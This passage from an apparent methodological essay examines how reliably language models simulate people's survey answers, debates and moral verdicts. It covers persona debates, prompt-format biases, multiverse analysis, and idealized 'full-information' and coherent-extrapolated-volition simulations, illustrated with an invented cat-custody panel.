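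The personas also got the differences between people wrong. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of demographic groups, covering every question. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49 and reversed it in 51. Personas with the same sex, age group, education and region were far too similar. On three of the environmental questions, asked in their original form with eight or nine options, two personas from the same group picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents.

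The answer format greatly changed the results on individual questions. With the original questionnaire, 94% of the personas favoured renewable-energy technology over recycling technology, compared with 12% when they chose between two statements. The choice of simulator mattered just as much. On the housing question, 100% of full personas favoured easier loans with GPT-6-luna, compared with 16% with Qwen 3.8 Flash. The real figure was 53%.

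### Debates in which nobody hears the others

Jang and colleagues assigned six personas to each debate, three on each side of a question according to their first ballots. The personas spoke once per round in random order and cast a private ballot after each of the three rounds. Only seven questions had enough personas on both sides. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides, and on six of the seven questions the even split became a clear majority.

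Part of that movement comes from how the personas were assigned to rooms. Each room was split three to three, but the personas were nearly unanimous on most of these questions, so the three dissenters usually came from a small minority of the 640. If all three join the majority, half the room has changed sides.

A room's starting opinions had little effect on where it ended. On six of the seven questions, rooms that began with everybody on one side ended close to rooms that began with everybody on the other. In the most extreme example, GPT-6-luna's rooms on childcare, six speakers who all started out preferring a better curriculum all ended up preferring more childcare services. The rooms did not converge on public opinion either, since the real survey result lay outside the range of their average endpoints on five of the seven questions.

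Jang and colleagues then reran the debates as *sealed monologues*, in which each persona spoke and voted at the same points but the prompt contained only that persona's own earlier speeches. The final votes were nearly the same. With GPT-6-sol, an average of 5.95 of the six speakers favoured climate adaptation after a debate and 6.00 after monologues. For tax benefits, the average was 0.05 in both formats. In five of the six models, the average difference between debates and monologues was less than half a speaker per group of six.

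The second control was a repeat of the ballot with no speeches. About 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, even at a temperature of 0, and the range across the six models was 5% to 30%. The rooms still stayed close to an even split, so rerun noise can't explain the movement. The personas had to write speeches for the rooms to move, but they did not have to read anyone else's.

One possible reason is that the instruction for a speech includes the question, the two positions and the discussion so far, but not the persona's first ballot. The model writes the speech as someone who has not yet taken a side, and the next ballot follows the speech. No opinion was fixed at the start, just as no object is fixed at the start of Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions. Some of the apparent changes of mind may therefore be second answers from a persona with no record of the first. Jang and colleagues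 list several possible mechanisms and don't choose between them.

Other speakers had a small effect on the results. For GPT-6-sol, the results of debates and monologues in the same room differed by 0.32 speakers more than two runs of the same monologue did. Most of this extra difference came from the question about penalties and voluntary efforts, the only one on which the personas were fairly evenly divided.

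A designer can't conclude from a thoughtful exchange that the speakers influenced one another. Two judging models scored the debates on justification, concern for the common good, respect and whether speakers responded to one another. The share of speeches that replied to specific earlier points rose with each round, from 70% in the first to 94% in the third. But sealed monologues scored at least as high on the first three measures, and debates where nobody changed sides scored at least as high as lively ones on everything except the common good. The scores are rough, since two human annotators agreed only weakly on most of them.

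### One line that stops people changing sides

Jang and colleagues next added a single line to the prompt for the first speech, telling the persona which side it supported. The prompts for the later speeches and the ballots didn't repeat it. The line reduced the share of speakers who changed sides over the three rounds from 48% to zero in GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% in the other five models. Having the persona argue for its side in an opening speech had about the same effect.

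In some rooms, Jang and colleagues assigned sides randomly, with probabilities based on the real survey, instead of giving each persona its own side. The line worked almost as well there, reducing the share of speakers who left their assigned side from about half to between 1% and 27%, depending on the model.

Personas keep their positions because their own speeches appear in the ballot prompt. In a separate run, no speaker who had argued for an assigned side left it. Hiding an ally's speeches from the ballot prompt changed nothing, but hiding the speaker's own speeches brought movement back to 47%. With the same people and the same question, adding or leaving out one line can thus determine whether nobody moves or the room swings to near-unanimity. Neither result is obviously right, because real citizens know what they thought at the start and some still change their minds.

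In the same study, Jang and colleagues compared simulated debates with a real 2017 deliberation among South Korean citizens on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 simulated citizens from the survey records of real respondents and had them debate in groups of six after reading both sides' arguments. Support for resuming construction rose from 57% to 59% in the real panel. After the simulated debates, a majority favored halting construction with all six models, and support for resuming ranged from 31% to 49%.

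They used the same simulated citizens to test whether the source of an argument matters. Each citizen received a statement against its current position, and only the label giving the statement's source changed. The table shows the percentage who switched sides.

| Model | Another participant | An expert | No source | The citizen's own last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 18.1 | 33.5 | 74.5 | 92.6 |
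| GPT-6-luna | 57.0 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.5 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 36.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 11.2 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 84.9 |

Between 81% and 93% of the simulated citizens switched when the label said that the argument was their own. That makes some sense, since someone who has just argued for halting construction presumably supports it. The effects of the other labels are harder to defend. An argument became less convincing when the label attributed it to a fellow participant, and in all six models an expert's name made it less convincing than no name. There is no matching experiment with people, but it would be surprising if an expert label made an argument this much less convincing to real citizens. Software attaches a name to every speech in a simulated discussion, so the names alone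 may make the speakers less convincing to each other.

### Whether the results carry over to moral dilemmas

Jang and colleagues asked policy questions, all of which have a moral side. Putting the environment before growth, or weighing nuclear waste against cheap electricity, involves a judgment about what matters and to whom. But the answers also depend on beliefs about costs and technology, and none of the questions is about who was at fault. The cat panel, in contrast, has to assign blame based on only a few facts.

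The main reason to expect similar results is that the mechanism has little to do with policy. Each ballot depends on the text before it, and the speaker's own speeches influence it more than anyone else's. Similarly, in the Reddit debates, GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict. Personas drawn from Reddit disputes would also write a speech before the second ballot, and they would not see the first ballot unless the designer included it.

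Other evidence suggests that fellow speakers may matter more in moral dilemmas. In sequential debates, GPT-4.1 agreed with Claude on 66% of the dilemmas, and on nearly 90% when it could read Claude's verdict first. This seems to conflict with the weak influence of fellow participants in Jang and colleagues' Korean study, but the setups differ. GPT-4.1 had not yet given a verdict, and it read another model's answer, which opened with an explicit verdict. In the Korean study, the speakers had already voted, and one model wrote every speech in a room.

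How evenly a question divides the simulator probably matters too. In the Korean debates, other speakers had the most influence on the one question that split the personas. Designers often choose moral dilemmas because people disagree about them, but that doesn't guarantee that the simulator is undecided. All of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's dilemmas had divided Reddit commenters, but GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in about four out of five.

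*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian and colleagues, 2025) does find a group effect on dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others. The study compared six models reasoning alone with the same models in discussions of two or three. When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, every model found the harm more acceptable in a group. Human groups shift in the same direction, though apparently for different reasons. The Korean results suggest also checking whether part of the models' shift comes from extra writing rather than from the discussion itself, since a model in a discussion writes several turns and a model answering alone may write one.

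Researchers can measure whether discussion improves judgment by using factual questions, which have right answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had judges read debates between two AI systems about little-known scientific and technological developments. The share of human judges with the right answer rose from 41% to 58%, while most of the weaker models that served as judges did not improve comparably. When copies of one model discussed their answers as a panel, correct minorities adopted the majority's answer more often than mistaken minorities did. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so a similar failure on the cat panel would go unnoticed.

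A designer can at least test whether the discussion affects the vote by comparing the cat panel with a sealed version. The sealed version takes 24 requests, like the original, and its prompts are shorter, but both versions need several runs.

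## Running one simulation under many setups and averaging the results

Isolating the six speakers on the cat panel from one another gives the designer one more setup, and possibly one more verdict, to choose from. Instead of choosing one, the designer could list the reasonable options for each design decision, run the simulation under every combination, and publish all the verdicts.

Statisticians already do this with ordinary data. In a *multiverse analysis*, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, a researcher repeats one analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce (*IPMAN*, 2026). Researchers usually present the results as a *specification curve*, which *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes as a curve of the results in order, shown with the decisions behind each one.

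Testing every combination is rarely practical, so published studies test combinations of only a few choices. Running each of the cat panel's 4,096 combinations once would take 98,304 requests.

### 252 simulations of the same 85 people

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, applied the method to 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires. One has six items on the belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins had language models predict each person's answers and varied four choices:

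- the model (nine, seven of them from OpenAI);
- the randomness or effort (four temperatures for five of the models, low or high reasoning effort for the other four);
- the demographic detail (none, age and gender, or an extensive profile);
- the packaging of the items (all eight in one request, one request per questionnaire, or one request per item).

That makes 252 setups. Cummins compared each with the real answers on three criteria.

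| Criterion | Human data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between real and simulated scores, just-world beliefs | 1 would be perfect | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Correlation between real and simulated scores, gut feelings | 1 would be perfect | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance between real and simulated spread of answers, just-world beliefs | 0.05 between two halves of the human sample | 0.19 on average |
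| Distance between real and simulated spread of answers, gut feelings | 0.03 between two halves of the human sample | 0.07 on average |
| Correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78, average 0.21 |

The mean over all setups, in the last row, is close to the human figure, but this is limited evidence for averaging. The human figure is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.45, and nothing guarantees that setups will scatter evenly around the truth. Small changes to a setup also had large effects. The most accurate setup, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24, but changing only the temperature gave 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

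Randomness between runs probably doesn't explain the spread, because the temperature-0 setups by themselves covered the whole range from −0.40 to 0.78. However, Cummins did not rerun any setup to measure its noise directly.

No setup was best throughout. Setups that ranked people more accurately on just-world beliefs tended to make somewhat larger errors on the correlation between the questionnaires, and how well a setup matched the spread of answers on one questionnaire was almost unrelated to how well it matched the spread on the other. One likely reason is that the criteria measure different things. A model that plays every conservative as a typical conservative may rank people roughly correctly and still overstate how strongly their attitudes are correlated. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) raises the same problem for simulated surveys that look accurate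 question by question.

### Why little demographic detail sometimes won

Extensive profiles helped the models rank people, but the seven setups that best matched the correlation between the questionnaires used at most minimal demographic information. Cummins measured the match by splitting the 85 people into random halves 1,000 times and checking how often each setup's correlation was closer to one half's than the other half's was. The best setup, GPT-5-nano with high reasoning effort and one request per questionnaire, had no information about the people and came closer than the real half in 89% of the splits that allowed a comparison.

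Cummins points out that this defeats the purpose of simulating particular people, but doesn't explain why it happens. Luck is a plausible explanation. Without a profile, every request for a given questionnaire is identical, and with separate requests, nothing links a simulated person's answers on one questionnaire to the same person's answers on the other. The underlying correlation is therefore zero. With 85 people, the observed correlations vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Roughly fifty of the 252 setups had no profile and used separate requests, so about four of them should land within 0.11 of the human correlation by chance. A search over many setups will rank those four highly.

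Persona descriptions can still help capture differences between groups. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of European survey data in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

### Rerunning a well-known study

Cummins then turned to *Out of One, Many*, a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues that has been cited more than 1,300 times. In its third study, they gave GPT-3 a real American's survey answers, written as an interview, and had it fill in one missing answer. They repeated this for every question, then compared how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the real and simulated data. The two patterns of association correlated at 0.72.

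The rerun used 500 of the original respondents and 66 setups, which varied the model, the temperature or effort, the format (interview, short narrative or bullet points) and the amount of information about each person. Fifty-three setups produced enough usable answers for the full comparison. Their correlations with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 (Llama 3.3 with the original interview format) to 0.84 (GPT-3.5 with a narrative profile), with a median of 0.58. When Cummins left out age, gender and race, which some models refused to guess, all 66 setups were usable and the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

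This doesn't show that the 2023 result was a fluke. Its correlation was above the median of the reruns, and its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.08 to 0.19 across the 53 rerun setups, none of which used GPT-3. But one setup reproducing the pattern doesn't show that language models in general reproduce it. Good performance didn't even carry over between Cummins's own two studies. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full profiles performed best in the rerun but ranked only at the 27th percentile on the correlation between the questionnaires.

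Cummins limits the conclusion to survey questions and expects simulations of interacting people to involve different choices. The cat panel involves more choices than a survey, so there is little reason to expect a narrower spread in its results.

### Thirty-two versions of one question

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, studied how the format of a question affects GPT-4's answers. They showed the model three sets of items, such as three groups of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They made 32 versions of each question by combining five two-way choices: the order of the two sets, which set got which label, whether the labels were letters or symbols, whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set, and whether it requested an explanation or ruled one out. Because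 they drew the sets at random, an unbiased judge would pick each position and each label half the time.

GPT-4 picked the first option 63% of the time and preferred the label B to C in 74% of cases. It chose the first option 54% of the time when the labels were letters and 73% when they were symbols, so replacing letters to remove the label bias would have strengthened the bias towards the first option. Asking for an explanation cut the preference for the first option from 68% to 58%. Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference, but the same statement made Llama 3.1 favour the second option.

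No single version was neutral for both models, so Brucks and Toubia advise running every version and taking the majority answer. If that is too much work, they recommend at least balancing order and labels. Labels matter for moral questions too. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" alone altered models' answers.

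With the majority answer, GPT-4 chose the second of the three sets 50.01% of the time and Llama 3.1 did so 50.06% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 32 versions treat the last two sets identically and which of them counts as "second" is arbitrary. The majority answer would therefore favour each about half the time however badly the model judged. Brucks and Toubia note that a coin flip is unbiased too, so they ran a separate test with single words, using a rough measure of similarity as the answer key. The majority answer was also more accurate in that test, but the cat dilemma has no answer key.

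### Biases that survive counterbalancing

Averaging over both answer orders cancels a pull towards the first option, because that pull favours the narrator in one order and counts against the narrator in the other. It does not cancel the pull towards the affirmative verdict, which Huang separated from the pull towards a word or position. Suppose a simulator has no view about the cat but affirms 71% of the time, as GPT-5.6-Luna did on Huang's lettered questions. The designer asks whether the narrator was at fault, and runs both answer orders with both assignments of letters. "Yes" means "at fault" in all four versions, so the simulator finds the narrator at fault 71% of the time on average.

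The designer can also ask the opposite question, whether the narrator acted acceptably. If the pull is equally strong there, the simulator again answers yes 71% of the time, which now counts as 29% at fault, and the two questions average 50%. But the pull may differ between the questions, as it did for Luna (0.42 on one and 0.13 on the other). With those values, the average would still put an undecided simulator at 57% at fault.

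Averaging also assumes that the simulated people stay the same in every setup, which can be false. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) found that when they changed one feature of a prompt, such as a product's price, the model also changed background facts that the prompt had left open, and the resulting estimates of demand could be implausible. Likewise, the model may simulate a sterner veterinary nurse when the prompt says "get rid of the cat" than when it says "give up the cat". The average would then mix the verdicts of two different nurses, even though the description of her never changed.

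### A ranking that exists only in the average

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's moral choices fit any ranking. Five models were shown pairs of wrongs, each described in one sentence, and asked which was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. A model that judges cruelty worse than cheating, and cheating worse than disloyalty, should also judge cruelty worse than disloyalty. Choices that violate this property, called *transitivity*, don't fit any single ranking.

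Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles, in both orders, for six groups of wrongs ranging from the most to the least serious. That gives 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer from the model's first token, which meant switching reasoning off.

Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking under the loosest standard, which requires the model to pick the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time. Eight did when the standard was 90%. Thirteen sets passed another test that allowed a model to switch between several rankings. Swapping the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical care from first place to sixth and nearly reversed the whole ranking. A model that mostly picks the same position would be expected to show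 a near reversal, because swapping the wrongs would reverse nearly all its choices.

When the results were averaged over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. Most people in an earlier human study agreed on those two places. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an "aggregation artifact" and write that it matched none of the individual sets. In their own results, this is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's average ranking is the same as its ranking of the fourth group of wrongs, in both orders.

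Averaging can also destroy a ranking. Suppose there are two setups and three wrongs (a lie, a broken promise and a theft), with probabilities from a numerical example by Wasson and colleagues.

| Judgment | First setup | Second setup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lie is worse than the broken promise | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| The broken promise is worse than the theft | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| The lie is worse than the theft | 90% | 0% | 45% |

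The first setup ranks the lie worst, then the broken promise, then the theft. The second ranks the broken promise worst, then the theft, then the lie. On average, the lie is worse than the broken promise, the broken promise is worse than the theft, and the theft is worse than the lie, a circular ranking that neither setup gives on its own.

These results don't show that counterbalancing itself is flawed, because the published average covers six groups of wrongs as well as two answer orders. Unlike the answer order, the group of wrongs changes the question being asked. A model might reasonably rank loyalty differently for a disloyal general than for a disloyal football coach. It is unclear how stable the rankings would be if one averaged over answer order alone, or if the models reasoned before answering.

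### Who chooses the list and the weights

The designer must choose which setups to average and how much weight to give each. Comparing prompts doesn't avoid this, because, as *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) observes, it finds the best prompt only within a limited set that reflects the researcher's intuitions.

The choice of which setups to average can decide the conclusion. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran 2,430 setups to test for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Some setups showed no anchoring or the reverse, and others showed more anchoring than is typical of people. A researcher could defend a selection of setups from either end of that range.

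Equal weights aren't neutral either. In Cummins's first study, 180 of the 252 setups use an OpenAI model, so a plain average is mostly an average of OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 also counts twice as much as GPT-5-mini, though nobody chose that weighting, because it was run at four temperatures and GPT-5-mini at only two effort levels. Statisticians can weight analyses by how well they predict observed data, but the designer has no observed data against which to check a simulated verdict on the cat.

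Cummins and the anchoring paper both recommend fixing the list of setups before seeing any verdicts, which at least stops the designer from dropping setups that give an unwelcome answer. The designer could also invite opponents to add setups. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) did something similar with AI agents, which had competing research perspectives and produced 4,392 analyses of one question about immigration and welfare.

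### Choosing the setup that fits human data

Where human answers exist, the designer can use them to choose the setup. Cummins split the real respondents in half, chose the setup that best matched the first half, and tested it on the second. With the 85 people, the chosen setup matched the first half almost exactly (0.169 against 0.165), but gave a correlation of −0.02 in the second half, where the real one was 0.357. In the rerun of the 2023 study, with 500 people, the chosen setup did much better, scoring 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. The sample size probably explains much of the difference. Cummins remarks that someone who needs this much human data might do better to collect the rest of it and skip the simulation.

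Many moral questions have no human answers to fit. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) propose testing only whether a model's judgment stays the same when irrelevant features change. They simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user seeks advice on one of 200 dilemmas and raises an argument for and an argument against an action. They tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, with reasoning on.

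Reversing the order of the two arguments changed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Switching between presenting both arguments in one message and presenting them in separate messages did so in 10% to 24%. Much of this variation doesn't show up in averages. When the user stated a view, ratings from the three models that responded to it shifted by only 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average, but by as much as 75% in single cases. The order of the arguments had a detectable average effect only when they arrived in separate messages, so a designer who had tested order in a single message would have concluded that it was harmless.

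Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, at a temperature of 0 and with a fixed random seed. They therefore have no measure of how much the results vary by chance, and some of the switches may be noise. A simulator that always sides with the narrator would also pass their test, as it would any test of stability.

### Eight setups for the cat panel

In this invented example, the designer varies three things about the cat panel and runs each combination 100 times. The question uses either "give up" or "get rid of", the ballot lists either "not at fault" or "at fault" first, and the panelists give their reasons either before or after their verdicts.

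| Verb | Printed first | Reasons | Runs that clear the narrator | Majority of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give up | not at fault | before | 80% | cleared |
| give up | not at fault | after | 90% | cleared |
| give up | at fault | before | 70% | cleared |
| give up | at fault | after | 60% | cleared |
| get rid of | not at fault | before | 40% | blamed |
| get rid of | not at fault | after | 60% | cleared |
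| get rid of | at fault | before | 30% | blamed |
| get rid of | at fault | after | 10% | blamed |

The panel clears the narrator in five of the eight setups. Reporting this as a five-to-three verdict, or as a 63% probability that the panel clears the narrator, wouldn't mean much because the setups aren't a random sample of anything.

The choices behind the verdicts are more informative, and *IPMAN* reports that scholars tend to favour reading a multiverse this way. Nobody has a reason to prefer one answer order, so the designer can average over the two. The panel then clears the narrator in 75% of runs with "give up" and 35% with "get rid of", whether the reasons come before or after the verdict. This turns the five-to-three majority into a tie, because the fifth setup on the narrator's side, in the sixth row, cleared the narrator only because of the order of the answers.

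Whether the reasons come before or after the verdict makes no difference on average, but it changes the effect of option order. Printing "not at fault" first adds 40 points to the narrator's support when the reasons come after the verdict and 10 points when they come before it. A designer who looked only at the average effect of each choice would miss this interaction.

The remaining choice is the verb, and no calculation can settle how much weight each wording deserves. On average, 55% of runs clear the narrator, so the overall verdict does too. If the designer adds "rehome" and it clears the narrator as often as "give up" does, the average rises to 62%. If the designer instead adds "abandon" and only 15% of those runs clear the narrator, the average falls to 42% and the verdict reverses. The designer can still report how much the conclusion depends on the weights. With the original two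 verbs, the average clears the narrator as long as "give up" gets more than 37.5% of the weight. Readers who think "get rid of" is the fairer description can then draw their own conclusion.

All eight setups also ask whether the narrator was at fault, so a tendency to affirm would lower every figure in the table. Checking for this takes another eight setups that ask the opposite question. The report should also name the model, which the designer held constant here, because *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) rightly argues that a simulated answer makes sense only together with the setup that produced it.

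Even if all eight setups had cleared the narrator, the designer could claim only that the verdict didn't depend on those three choices. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh found a similarly consistent result when they simulated Democrats and Republicans answering three questions from a 2024 American election survey. The simulated parties differed in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of the setups. But on the well-posed questions, the simulated gap was 1.7 to 2.2 times as wide as the real one.

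## Simulating people who are better informed and more reflective than anyone is

Crainic, Yee and Koh could tell that their simulated parties disagreed too much because real voters had answered the same questions. Leike's proposal to build towards coherent extrapolated volition has no such check. Suppose the designer of the cat panel wants to know what the retired veterinary nurse would think if she knew every relevant fact and had years to reflect. The designer adds this condition to her description and the model writes a verdict, but nobody can ask the better-informed nurse whether she agrees with it.

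### What a person would want with full information

The idea behind such a sentence predates language models. People often want something only because they are mistaken about it, so some philosophers define a person's good as what that person would want if they weren't mistaken. These definitions are called *full-information theories*.

In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt defined a rational desire as one that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". As Velleman (1988) describes this process in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a person draws on logic, the accepted science of her day and publicly available evidence, and repeatedly and vividly pictures each piece of information that would affect her desires. Peter Railton, quoted in Loeb (1995), defined a person's good in 1986 as "what he would want himself to want" if he saw his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

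Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt's definition requires only established facts, whereas Railton's requires full information, and that only Railton's asks what the informed person would want the actual person to want. A nurse who already knows where the cat would be happiest doesn't want to ask anyone about it, but she would want her uninformed self to ask. The prompts "You know everything relevant. What do you want?" and "You know everything relevant. What should your present self want?" may therefore produce different answers, and each has a respectable philosophical source.

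### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) extended this kind of idea from one person to humanity, looking for a goal to give a future AI far more capable than people. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B.

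Yudkowsky asks what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. His proposed AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, suggests that nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips.

Each clause becomes a design decision when someone tries to simulate the result.

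| Clause | What a designer might do | What remains to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | add facts to the prompt | which facts, in what order and wording |
| Thought faster | ask for longer reasoning | how long, and when to stop |
| Were more the people we wished we were | tell the model to play the nurse as she would like to be | what she would like to be, which her description doesn't say |
| Had grown up farther together | let the six people talk for many rounds | who speaks when, and what each one sees |

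Yudkowsky imagined an AI that starts with a complete readout of Fred's brain, or at least an approximate model of his mind, whereas the designer of the cat panel starts with a 40-word description of a nurse. The simulator has to invent both the nurse and how knowledge would change her, so two runs may start with different nurses as well as end with different ones.

### The idealizing instruction is part of the persona

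An *idealizing instruction* is the part of the prompt that tells the model to play someone wiser or better informed than a real person. A model told "you have reflected on this for a thousand years" writes as such a character would probably speak, based on the sages, judges and philosophers in its training text, without having done the reflection. If those characters tend to be calm and forgiving, a simulated nurse given this instruction will become calmer and more forgiving, whether or not a thousand years of reflection would have changed a real nurse that way.

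Yudkowsky writes that calling a process "volition-extrapolating", his own term, doesn't make it so, since one could give the same name to a process that replaces a person with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

If the prompt includes the fact that older cats often stop eating after a move, the model can reason from it. But describing the nurse as knowing everything about cats leaves the model with only what it would have known anyway. A designer who does both at once can't tell which one changed the verdict.

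Fitting the setup to human data helped Cummins when there were enough respondents, but it is impossible here because no idealized people have answered any questions. A designer can still check whether a simulator predicts how real people's views change when they become somewhat better informed and more reflective. The 2017 deliberation on South Korea's nuclear reactors allows such a check, and all six of Jang and colleagues' simulators got its outcome wrong. If a simulator mispredicts the effect of a real deliberation, there is little reason to trust its account of a much longer one.

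Yudkowsky's notion of *distance* suggests another partial check. A conclusion is at short distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, at medium distance if she would first need long education and argument, and at long distance if her present self would find it incomprehensible. The designer could show real veterinary nurses the simulated verdict with its reasons and ask if they accept it. Their agreement would be weak evidence by itself, since a well-written case for the opposite verdict might also persuade them, so the designer would have to show that case to a second group and compare. Neither group could assess a conclusion at long distance, so people can check the most ambitious simulations least.

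### Why idealization may have no single result

There may be no fact about what the fully informed nurse would conclude, because she could become fully informed in several ways and end up with different views. Critics of full-information theories raised this problem long before language models, and even a perfect simulator would face it.

Velleman's objection to Brandt is that presenting the same facts differently can arouse different desires. Brandt's procedure calls for vivid presentation, but a designer can describe the cat's next eight months vividly as a series of strange rooms or as a series of new people who feed it. Both descriptions may be accurate and complete. This is the framing problem again, and more information doesn't help here because the designer has to frame that information too.

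Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. His target is the idea that a person's fully informed preferences could rank the lives open to her. A summary on the forum LessWrong by the writer Gwern, *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument. Some information about a life may be available only to someone who lives it. To compare a life spent caring for animals with a life spent travelling, the nurse would therefore have to live both, and there are two ways to arrange that:

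- In the *serial* version, she lives one life after the other and remembers both. But someone who begins the travelling life with decades of memories of animals is no longer living the life that the actual nurse would have lived.
- In the *amnesia* version, she forgets each life before starting the next. She then experiences each one properly, but she judges each from inside it, and the judgments may conflict. Something still has to combine them, and the lives themselves don't supply a rule for doing so.

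Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticizes the same ideal, which she calls a "birds-eye point of view" over all of one's possible lives. She argues that what a person takes from an experience depends on who she is by then, and therefore on the order of her experiences.

Both of Sobel's versions can be closely reproduced in a simulation. If the nurse reads about the two lives in one conversation, the account of the first is still in the prompt when she judges the second. If she reads about them in separate conversations, she judges each life with no memory of the other, and the designer has to combine the two verdicts. The human order effects described earlier suggest that the two methods could give different results.

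Critics of Sobel reply that he demands too much. Gwern argues that the objections depend on the premise that the informed judge never makes a mistake. Any moral theory would fail that standard, since someone can always construct a case in which its followers err. According to Gwern's summary, Stephen Campbell's 2006 thesis accepts a rough ranking of lives, like people's rankings of ice cream flavours, and Anton Tupa's thesis from the same year argues that a judge can assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it.

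These replies seem good enough to defend full-information theories as accounts of a good life, because an account can be useful and still leave close cases open. They help designers less, since designers mostly want simulated verdicts on close cases, where a rough ranking gives no answer.

Some philosophers sympathetic to idealization have raised the more general problem of how to choose the procedure. Suppose the nurse has all the facts, but her sympathy for the cat still conflicts with her belief that nobody owes an ex-partner free pet care. She might give more weight to the principle or to the feeling, think alone or argue with others, and stop after a month or a century. More facts wouldn't settle which way of reflecting is best, because that is itself a question about what she should value.

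Letting her choose how to reflect doesn't fully solve this. The actual nurse may be as torn about that as she is about the cat, and her preferred method may be a poor one. If the idealized nurse chooses instead, someone must already have decided how to idealize her. Her approval afterwards is too easy a test of the procedure, because one that made her indifferent to animals might well leave her pleased with the change.

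A reader commenting on *Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch's argument about why anyone would idealize at all. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time is independent of the watch, and a good battery makes the reading more likely to be correct. If the time simply were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Likewise, making the nurse better informed brings her closer to the truth about the cat only if that truth is independent of her reactions. Someone who thinks that her informed reactions *make* a verdict right needs another reason to prefer them to her present ones. The commenter isn't sure how far this affects Yudkowsky's proposal, but it does affect the designer, who should know whether the simulation is meant to estimate a moral fact or to report what certain people would come to want.

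### Counting only what every procedure agrees on

One reply is to accept that there are many idealization procedures and count only the conclusions they share. In this invented example, the designer idealizes the cat panel in four ways and records how often it agrees with each of three statements.

| Statement | Facts about the cat first | Facts about the break-up first | Long reflection alone | Long discussion |
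|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up the cat was wrong | 70% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| The narrator should have looked for a foster home first | 85% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Leaving the cat on the street would have been wrong | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

If a statement counts only when the panel agrees at least 70% of the time under every procedure, the panel has a view about the foster home and the street but none about the original question. On that question, the panel leans clearly one way or the other depending on the procedure, but the 49% average makes it look undecided.

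The rule is harder to manipulate than an average, because adding a procedure can remove a shared conclusion but never create one. But a single bizarre procedure, such as one that teaches the panel to enjoy cruelty, could remove every shared conclusion. So the designer must decide which procedures are reasonable, which again involves values. Raising the threshold from 70% to 80% would also remove the conclusion about the foster home.

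Yudkowsky anticipated much of this. He uses *spread* for the unpredictability of an extrapolated wish, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He uses *muddle* for self-contradiction, as when someone would want the banana only if he didn't get it. Spread, muddle and distance all reduce the weight of a wish.

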